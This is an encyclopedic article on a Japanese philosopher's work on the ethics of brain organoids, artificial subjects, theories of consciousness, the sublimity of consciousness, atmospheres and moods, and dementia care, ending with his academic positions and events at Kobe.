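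Some researchers reject the idea of levels of consciousness, and even if there are levels, they may not differ in how they feel. In 2021, Niikawa, Sakaguchi and Sawai thought it fairly plausible that existing organoids feel energetic or listless, and that these feelings are good or bad for them, whereas the 2022 paper treats such experiences only as a possibility. In 2021 they still ranked existing organoids far below people and other animals in moral status, because the organoids' good and bad experiences would be so limited, and so they held that research into human disease could justify using organoids.

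The rules in the 2022 paper cover organoids that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences:

1. The expected benefits must justify the moral costs, and researchers should overestimate possible harm to the organoids rather than underestimate it.
2. Researchers should use these organoids only if material without such experiences will not do.
3. They should use as few as possible.
4. They should cause no more harm than the research requires.
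5. They should not give organoids the capacity for more sophisticated good or bad experiences than the research requires.
6. They should not cause severe long-term harm unless some critically important purpose requires it.
7. They should rank organoids by how sophisticated these experiences can be, and use the lowest rank that serves the purpose.

In the glucose case, rules 4 and 6 would require the higher metabolic level. If damage felt bad to organoids, and worse to more complex ones, rule 7 would require a scientist whose experiment involved damaging organoids to use the simplest kind that would work for the experiment.

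The list revises a proposal by the bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu. They assumed that an organoid is not conscious until it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus, and they left organoids below that stage under the ordinary rules for stem-cell research. Niikawa and colleagues drop this category because some theories imply that even these organoids are conscious. The ranking also replaces Koplin and Savulescu's extra rules for organoids that could develop advanced cognitive capacities.

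### When to give up the assumption

If the precautionary principle led to a ban on organoid research, patients might lose treatments that the research would have produced. Niikawa and colleagues accept this as a reason to withdraw the principle after seeing its consequences, but not as a reason against applying it in the first place. They allow withdrawal only if the principle would seriously harm human well-being and most theories of consciousness imply that the being in question is not conscious.

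They illustrate the rule with macaques and robots. If macaques turned out to have experiences as sophisticated as ours, experiments on them would have to stop, even if this greatly hindered neuroscience, because most theories imply that macaques are conscious. The robot in their other example is a caregiver so capable that the people in its care sometimes mistake it for a human being. If we assume that it is conscious, working it until its body is damaged looks unacceptable. But if most theories limited consciousness to living things that evolved, we could withdraw that assumption for the sake of the people who need care.

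Another worry is that, if panpsychism is true, the principle might require concern for amoebas and even particles. The authors reply that the principle is meant for ethical problems people already face, and that nobody faces a serious one about how to treat an amoeba for its own sake. They add that no panpsychist explicitly claims that particles feel pleasure or pain. If the principle did demand significant concern for such things, the burden would justify withdrawing it.

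These replies keep the principle workable, but they bring back the question it was meant to avoid. To find out what most theories imply, someone must decide which theories count and whether they count equally. In the 2021 paper, Niikawa, Sakaguchi and Sawai had made withdrawal of the principle depend on costs alone, and they wrote that in practice people would adjust the strictness of the rules to avoid withdrawing it. An organoid's protection would then depend partly on what people are able to give up.

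### Later work on organoids

PhilPeople lists a second organoid paper from 2022, *Mapping the Ethical Issues of Brain Organoid Research and Application*, which Niikawa wrote with Sawai and seven others. Niikawa, Hayashi and Sawai (2023) then considered what kind of thing an organoid is in *A Teleological Approach to the Ontological Status of Human Cerebral Organoids*. This short commentary responds to Zilio and Lavazza, who argue that we need to answer that question to identify an organoid's moral status. Niikawa and his coauthors find the argument persuasive and propose a teleological approach, meaning one that appeals to ends or purposes. The 2022 rules concerned only what organoids might experience.

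In the 2025 review *Beyond consciousness*, Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues write that consciousness "may not be the most immediate ethical concern" about organoids. Many theories imply that current organoids in a dish are unlikely to be conscious, and most organoid researchers agree. The review also covers consent from cell donors and the welfare of animals that receive transplants. In one experiment, mice with transplanted organoids showed a stronger fear response, and Niikawa and his colleagues suggest that such mice may deserve more protection than ordinary ones.

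Kataoka and colleagues also point out limits to the 2022 argument. They warn that reasoning from an organoid's likeness to the human brain may overlook profound differences in structure, and they cite the 2022 paper as an example of such reasoning. They consider precaution ethically prudent, but add that wrongly treating organoids as conscious could restrict research and harm people in the long run. They want scientists to keep improving their methods for detecting consciousness instead of relying on precaution.

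Niikawa also co-wrote, with 29 others, a consensus paper by the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, which followed a meeting in Singapore in November 2024. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan et al., 2026) recommends robust consent procedures, regulation that can adapt to new developments, and public communication that does not encourage talk of "mini-brains". It also recommends that ethicists compare organoids with related experimental models and respond to concerns about consciousness in proportion to the risk.

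Their version of precaution is narrower. It protects organoids that could plausibly be sentient, meaning capable of pleasant and unpleasant experience, but not the many that show no plausible sign of it. The closer an organoid comes to sentience, the stronger the justification researchers need. The group argues that banning work on possibly sentient organoids would be inconsistent while laboratories use mice, which are certainly sentient. A ban might even increase suffering if scientists used more animals instead. In practice, this position may differ little from the 2022 one, because the 2022 rules also apply only to organoids that can have good or bad experiences.

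### Artificial subjects

In a workshop talk on 30 August 2022, Niikawa discussed artificial beings such as organoids. The published text, *人工主体の倫理* ("The ethics of artificial subjects", 2023), is a summary of the talk in Li Qian's words.

According to Li's summary, Niikawa begins by distinguishing conscious subjects from agents, which are able to act. On some theories, acting requires desires and intentions, while on others it requires only flexible, independent behaviour. A person with locked-in syndrome, and perhaps an organoid, can be conscious without being an agent. A person with a sleep disorder such as sleepwalking, and perhaps a robot, can be an agent without being conscious.

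Niikawa then adds quasi-conscious subjects, which appear conscious to people whether or not they are, and quasi-agents, which appear to act whether or not they do. Something can become a quasi-conscious subject without itself changing, if people come to see it differently. Researchers therefore need to study artificial beings in two ways. In the intrinsic approach, they ask what theories of consciousness and agency imply about a being's own properties and abilities. In the relational approach, they describe how people experience the being and survey what people think of it.

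A problem for the intrinsic approach is that nobody knows which theory is right. Niikawa therefore considers whether it would be reasonable to treat something as a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally for their own sake) if it appears conscious, and as a moral agent if it appears to act. Precaution gives this proposal some support, since we could treat an apparent moral patient as a real one until we have evidence that it is not.

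Critics could call an ethics based on appearances unscientific and populist, because it relies on popular impressions where it should rely on theory. They could also call it human-centred, because it would let people disregard a being that is conscious but does not appear so. Organoids show how serious the second objection is. A pea-sized piece of tissue probably strikes few people as conscious, so this ethics would protect it poorly, even though the precautionary argument was meant to protect such beings. It would also favour the lifelike caregiving robot, from which the 2022 paper would allow people to withdraw protection.

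Niikawa's alternative draws on virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. An empathetic person would probably care for something that appeared conscious. Caring for it develops empathy, and treating it as a mere object may damage empathy, so we have a reason to care for it even if it is not a moral patient. This answers the charge of populism fairly well, because public opinion no longer decides what has moral status. It answers the charge of human-centredness less well, because empathy also responds to appearances.

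It also remains unclear how many people, and which people, must find something conscious before it counts as a quasi-conscious subject. In Li's summary, Niikawa makes this depend on context, so the same being could be a quasi-conscious subject in one situation but not another, and people should treat it accordingly. Kataoka and colleagues later mention a similar idea from AI ethics, which bases a system's moral status on whether people perceive it as conscious. They describe work on attitudes towards organoids as underdeveloped but worth pursuing.

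### Biological theories and machines

The intrinsic approach needs theories that researchers can apply to new kinds of being. In a 2024 survey, Niikawa and Yasushi Ogusa compare two theories that treat consciousness as a biological phenomenon, one by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka and the other by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt. Both pairs hold that consciousness depends on neurobiological processes, not on information or functions that a non-living system could have. They also think that it first evolved in the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and that all vertebrates and some invertebrates have it.

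Ginsburg and Jablonka look for an ability that only a conscious animal could have, and propose unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of features, such as something yellow and black that buzzes, predicts food or pain. It can also connect events separated in time and quickly revise what it has learned. Feinberg and Mallatt instead look for a detailed neural map of the animal's body or surroundings in the case of perception, and for the ability to learn new whole-body behaviour through reward and punishment in the case of feelings.

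Both pairs set robots and AI aside. Ginsburg and Jablonka decline to claim that a machine capable of unlimited associative learning would be conscious. They treat this ability only as positive evidence of consciousness, so a machine's failure to learn in this way would not show that it lacked consciousness.

Niikawa and Ogusa suggest that scientists might extend these tests to organoids. Researchers have connected cultured brain tissue to a simple computer game, which the tissue learned to play, and have grown organoids with eye-like tissue that responds to light. Scientists might test an organoid in a virtual environment for either kind of learning and look for neural maps in one with eye-like tissue. Niikawa and Ogusa add that it is unclear whether such tissues are organisms, and that the four theorists probably did not intend this use.

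They assess both theories provisionally. They find Ginsburg and Jablonka's strategy well thought out, but report that experiments have not yet established the link between this kind of learning and consciousness. Such experiments are hard to design because scientists would first need an independent way to tell whether an animal is conscious. They also think Feinberg and Mallatt give too little reason for choosing their signs.

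The theories differ most over what consciousness is for. Feinberg and Mallatt explain consciousness by its contribution to survival. Ginsburg and Jablonka hold that it gives animals goals of their own beyond survival, such as seeking pleasure. Niikawa and Ogusa find this idea attractive and think it could help explain why conscious beings have a special moral status. However, the idea conflicts with standard evolutionary biology, and they leave open whether it is an old-fashioned philosophical illusion or could fit into an evolutionary theory.

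Niikawa's remarks about machines are conditional. ASHBi, Sawai's institute at Kyoto, issued the press release *Kobe and Kyoto researchers propose a framework for conducting ethical research* (2022) about the organoid paper. In it, Niikawa and Sawai say that research may one day find consciousness in something we now believe lacks it. ASHBi adds that the framework could apply to anything people perceive as conscious, even robots. The paper instead requires that some theory of consciousness imply that the robot is conscious.

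The sources consulted, up to December 2026, contain no direct statement by Niikawa on whether an AI system could be conscious. The closest is a remark in the 2025 review, where Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues note that systems combining living neurons with computers could address the doubts of people who think consciousness cannot arise from inorganic material.

KAKEN also lists Niikawa as a member of a Kobe project on privacy controls for AI in smart glasses. Masahiko Tsukamoto leads the project, which runs from fiscal year 2022 to 2026. In 2022, Niikawa and Eiji Maruyama gave an invited talk on the privacy problems of smart glasses to a Japanese non-profit organisation for wearable computing.

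## Aesthetics of consciousness, care research and the present role

Niikawa's 2020 map of consciousness studies included the question of whether consciousness has aesthetic value, about which philosophers had written very little. In aesthetics, they had discussed experiences mainly as responses to other things. A sculpture may be beautiful because it delights people who look at it carefully, but it doesn't follow that their delight is beautiful. Niikawa's recent papers are about whether experiences, such as this delight, can themselves have aesthetic properties.

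### Awe as evidence

In *Consciousness Is Sublime* (2025), Niikawa argues that consciousness as such is sublime, whatever the experience happens to be about. Niikawa compares it with seeing volcanoes and glaciers in one view in Iceland, and with watching Notre-Dame burn while Parisians sang. Both sights made Niikawa feel small and overwhelmed, yet unable to look away. The argument has three premises:

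1. Awe at something gives a person prima facie justification for believing that it is sublime, meaning justification that holds unless something defeats it.
2. Niikawa feels awe at consciousness when introspecting it.
3. Nothing defeats the justification that this awe provides.

Premise 1 applies a more general view about emotions to awe. On this view, if someone sees a wasp and feels afraid, the fear gives them some reason to believe the wasp is dangerous. Niikawa defends only a modest version. The fear may need support from perception or from a background belief that wasps are aggressive, and it stops justifying anything if the person realises there was no good reason to be afraid. Niikawa thinks this version is modest enough that the burden of proof lies with anyone who rejects it.

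Premise 2 depends on what awe is. Niikawa takes it to combine pleasure with some discomfort, to present its object as overwhelming, and to include a desire to understand it. Niikawa reports feeling all of this when attending to certain features of consciousness. One is its mystery: if we learned that the flavour of a whisky is identical to activity in the brain, we would still want to ask how that could be so, whereas nobody asks how the wrestler The Undertaker can be identical to Mark Calaway. Another is that consciousness makes our lives worth living, or at least much more so than they would otherwise be. Niikawa also marvels at how well organised experience is, with its unity and its division into foreground and background.

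Niikawa evidently feels this awe, but it may not be well founded. David Papineau attributes part of the mystery to a stubborn intuition that consciousness and the brain are distinct. Niikawa replies that consciousness will remain mysterious as long as the intuition lasts. This reply explains why the feeling would persist, but doesn't justify it. If the intuition is false, part of the awe rests on a mistake, and discovering the mistake should weaken its justification, by the standard Niikawa applies to fear. The other two features could still support the awe.

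The obvious objection to premise 3 is that most people feel no awe at consciousness. If someone finds chewing gum on the pavement beautiful while everyone else finds it disgusting, their pleasure is poor evidence of beauty. Niikawa replies that people asked to judge consciousness aesthetically would be puzzled, whereas people asked about the gum would call it ugly. Many of us need to learn some art history to appreciate contemporary art, and Niikawa thinks we likewise need to learn something about consciousness and introspect in an appreciative spirit. Even Niikawa feels no awe while working on the explanatory gap between consciousness and the physical world.

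Niikawa accepts that the justification would fail if competent and well-informed people took the right attitude and still felt no awe, but leaves it to sceptics to find such people. This test is fair only if we can tell who has the right attitude without asking whether they felt awe, and Niikawa doesn't say how to do that.

A further objection is that values usually depend on physical properties, as the danger of a cliff depends on its height. No physical property seems to make consciousness sublime, so perhaps it only appears sublime. Niikawa replies that this requirement holds only for properties that nothing abstract can have, such as being square. Sublimity is exempt because mathematical laws can be sublime. This reply may exempt too much, since a plot or an argument can be balanced, and Niikawa uses the balance of a sculpture as an example of a value with a physical basis. If balance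 is exempt, the requirement no longer explains why a sculpture of the wrong shape would only seem balanced.

### Why it would matter morally

On a standard view, consciousness matters morally only because conscious beings can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. David Chalmers asks us to imagine beings that have rich perceptions and thoughts but no such experiences. It seems monstrous to kill one of them to save an hour on the way to work, but Chalmers does not explain why they matter. Niikawa suggests that killing them destroys something sublime, as destroying a mountain landscape might.

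This gives a limited answer to a question that Niikawa's 2022 paper on organoids left open. The argument does not show that these beings are moral patients, since we can have reason to preserve a mountain even though it has no interests. Their consciousness also lacks much of one awe-inspiring feature, because nothing can feel good or bad to them. An organoid with very simple experiences would have little complexity to admire either, so mainly the mystery of its consciousness would be left to inspire awe.

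### The argument with Uriah Kriegel

Niikawa wrote a companion paper, *The sublime of consciousness* (2025), with Uriah Kriegel, a philosopher at Rice University. They start from the claim that something is sublime if and only if it is fitting to feel awe at its existence, then argue that awe at the existence of consciousness is fitting. In his solo paper, Niikawa treats one person's awe as evidence, while in the joint paper he and Kriegel ask whether awe would be the right response for anyone who felt it.

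By "fitting" they mean right given the information a person has, which is not the same as accurate. If scientists stimulate a brain in a vat so that it seems to see a strawberry, the experience is inaccurate but right for the input. If a man hallucinates purple swans all over New York, and one happens to coincide with a real swan that someone has dyed purple, his experience of that swan is accurate only by luck.

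Niikawa and Kriegel defend the fittingness of awe by taking its elements in turn:

- **Ungraspability:** We cannot make sense of how the taste of whisky could exist in a world of particles.
- **Overwhelmingness:** Before consciousness evolved, the universe was like a scattered collection of rocks, and nothing mattered to anything. Its appearance was the universe "waking up", and nothing bigger has ever happened.
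- **Mixed feelings:** The mystery delights us, and so does the thought that conscious beings like us bring value into the world. But it is bitter not to understand where value comes from, or how we can be what we are.

The organised complexity of experience, which the solo paper includes, plays no part here.

This approach deals better with Papineau's point. Even a materialist who thinks that a perfectly informed reasoner would find no explanatory gap can agree that bafflement is the right response for us. But if fitting awe is what makes something sublime, sublimity may vary with knowledge, and consciousness might not be sublime for beings who understood it fully. Other philosophers think that things are sublime independently of our responses, and for them Niikawa and Kriegel claim only that fitting awe is prima facie evidence of sublimity. They also say that their list of the elements of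 awe is not exhaustive, so showing that each listed element is fitting does not quite show that awe is.

KAKENHI grants on introspection and on enactive theory supported both papers, as did the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development.

### Experiences as artworks

If the argument works, every experience is sublime. Niikawa and Kriegel think it more plausible that only some experiences are beautiful, such as intricate insights or fine sentiments. Niikawa calls a wider study of these properties consciousness aesthetics, and Niikawa (2024) presented it as a new field in a talk for Consciousness Club Tokyo.

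In the article *Consciousness Aesthetics* (2025), listed on PhilPeople, Niikawa asks what aesthetic properties experiences can have, how we can appreciate them, and whether experiences can be artworks. In an undated talk of the same title in Luxembourg, Niikawa asked instead in what ways we can regard experiences as works of art, which presupposes that there are some. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how something that only one person can ever inspect could be an artwork, and what counts as making an experience, since most experiences just happen to us.

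Niikawa's chapter on aesthetic introspection, in a 2026 handbook edited by the philosopher Anna Giustina, distinguishes three types of aesthetic introspection by their roles, according to PhilArchive. In the first, someone looking at a painting introspects in the course of judging that the painting is beautiful. In the second, a feeling presents their own experience to them as beautiful, as awe at consciousness seems to do. In the third, introspection leads them to an aesthetic judgement about an aesthetic experience.

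It is still an open question whether this work amounts to a field. In *Prospects for an Aesthetic of Consciousness*, Giustina (2025) says her earlier work reached quite negative conclusions about pursuing the aesthetics of consciousness as a distinct research programme. She is now more optimistic, but recommends a different method from the one philosophers use in the epistemology and ethics of consciousness. She suggests studying the aesthetic value of particular kinds of experience, and how people know, contemplate and create such experiences.

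### Atmospheres and moods

A party can have a joyful atmosphere even for a guest who stays gloomy. Niikawa has studied the nature of such atmospheres with Pablo Fernandez Velasco, a philosopher at the University of Stirling. In *What are atmospheres?*, Fernandez Velasco and Niikawa (2025) describe atmospheres as holistic, because they emerge from many aspects of a setting together. People grasp them through the body and feeling. Atmospheres are also "quasi-objective", meaning we cannot fully describe them in terms of the setting or the person alone.

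The main existing theory explains atmospheres through affordances, possibilities for action that people perceive directly. A door handle affords grasping, and a party affords dancing and chatting. The philosopher Tonino Griffero holds that an atmosphere unifies many affordances and arouses feelings. Caldarola (2025), in *Atmospheres, Environments, and Affects*, describes two objections from Fernandez Velasco and Niikawa. The first is that things with an atmosphere seem significant to us but typically don't suggest anything to do. The second is that we can perceive a possible action without performing it, so perceiving a possible feeling should not be enough to arouse it.

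Fernandez Velasco and Niikawa build their own theory on Barbara Vetter's account of potentiality. A key has the potential to open a certain lock, and the lock has a matching potential, so together they have a joint potentiality. Similarly, a setting can prompt certain actions and bodily responses, and a person can respond in those ways. Fernandez Velasco and Niikawa identify an atmosphere with high-level relations among many such joint potentialities. Caldarola illustrates this with a shady street. The darkness and the dilapidated buildings can each make people wary, and people are disposed to react to both. The shady atmosphere is a relation among these potentialities.

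Caldarola agrees that settings have atmospheres but denies that atmospheres must involve feeling. She argues that it is simpler to say a detached observer can perceive a joyful atmosphere and feel nothing. She suggests that philosophers are misled because places often move us when we experience them from inside, as when people in virtual reality feel afraid on a simulated plank high above the ground. This would explain why the theory looked attractive even if it is false, but it does not show that it is false. The central disagreement is whether the gloomy guest still feels the party's pull in the body, as Fernandez Velasco and Niikawa hold, or may only notice it, as Caldarola thinks.

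Niikawa also uses atmospheres to explain what moods are about. In an undated talk abstract, *The Intentionality of Moods*, he points out that the usual philosophical views, that moods are about everything or about nothing, fit only some moods. Someone who wakes up anxious may have no idea what the anxiety is about, but someone anxious in a strained meeting is anxious about that meeting. If moods are about atmospheres, one theory can cover both cases. In *Atmospheres and the Intentionality of Moods* (2026), Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco add that the nature of atmospheres explains why moods are so elusive.

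The meeting is a good case against the two usual views, but a third rival can probably explain it too. According to *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods* (2019), moods are about a person's total environment, seen in a good or bad light. The anxious morning is harder for Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco to explain, because the bedroom may be just as pleasant as it was the night before. Either the anxiety itself gives the room an anxious atmosphere, in which case the mood creates the thing it is about, or the mood is mistaken about the room.

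### Families living with dementia

Niikawa also studies relationships in which one person's mind is changing. From fiscal year 2023 to 2025, Niikawa led a project on interdisciplinary approaches to current problems in psychiatric care, funded by a KAKENHI grant in a category for JSPS fellows, according to Japan's National Institute of Informatics. In 2024, Xue Li and Niikawa gave an invited talk on the phenomenology (first-person description) of living with loved ones who have dementia. Judging by the talk's grant number, the same grant seems to have supported it.

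PhilPeople also lists a study by Niikawa on family carers of people with dementia. Earlier research had described the carers' grief and uncertainty. This study is about how their relationships change as the dementia progresses and how culture shapes those changes.

A more philosophical paper addresses what Pauline Boss of the University of Minnesota calls ambiguous loss, a loss that remains unclear and unresolved (Boss, 2022, *Caregiving Through Uncertain Times*). A soldier missing in action is physically absent but present in the family's thoughts, while a person with dementia is physically present but seems psychologically absent. *Alzheimer's Disease Caregiver Characteristics and Their Relationship with Anticipatory Grief* describes how this uncertainty can stop families from reorganising their roles, so that relationships freeze or turn into conflict.

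In *The We-Relationship as a Key to Addressing Dementia-Related Ambiguous Loss* (2026), Niikawa and co-authors propose that carers cultivate "we-relationships". Roughly, people have such a relationship if they do something together and can describe it with "we" as the subject. For example, a daughter and her father might sing an old song together. They argue that we-relationships can improve the time carers spend with their relatives, and that health and social care systems should do more to support them.

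The proposal does not require the loss to end, so it suits a condition that Boss says nobody can cure or fix. It is easiest to apply while the person can still take part. When a carer washes someone who no longer responds, "we are having a bath" may describe the carer's hope more than what the two are doing. How much we-relationships help carers is also an empirical question.

### Position and events at Kobe

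NII lists Niikawa as an associate professor at Kobe in 2025. Kobe University still called Niikawa a lecturer in a notice dated 29 January 2025, so the promotion probably came later that year. Niikawa was still an associate professor in February 2026. NII also lists a 2023 Japanese book on applied philosophy that Niikawa wrote with two others.

Niikawa and Kriegel organised the *Kobe Philosophy of Consciousness Conference* (2023), which ran from 13 to 15 December with eight speakers. Niikawa spoke on mood and atmosphere, and Giustina on moods as ways of being inwardly aware of oneself. Andrew Lee, who also spoke, has argued that only certain kinds of consciousness, not consciousness as such, have ethical value. Niikawa and Kriegel reply in their joint paper that consciousness as such would have aesthetic value even if Lee is right.

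The Kobe Philosophy Seminar Series began the same month and had reached its fifteenth event by December 2025. Niikawa's documented link to the series is the introspection grant, which helped pay for *Kobe Philosophy Seminar Series 3* (2024), a talk on artificial consciousness by Aida Elamrani of the Institut Jean Nicod. Xue Li was the contact for the event.

On 17 and 18 February 2026, Kobe's Innovative Ethics project held the Science of Subjectivity Symposium, where philosophers and neuroscientists discussed how to study the conscious mind. The narrative consciousness programme supported the event.
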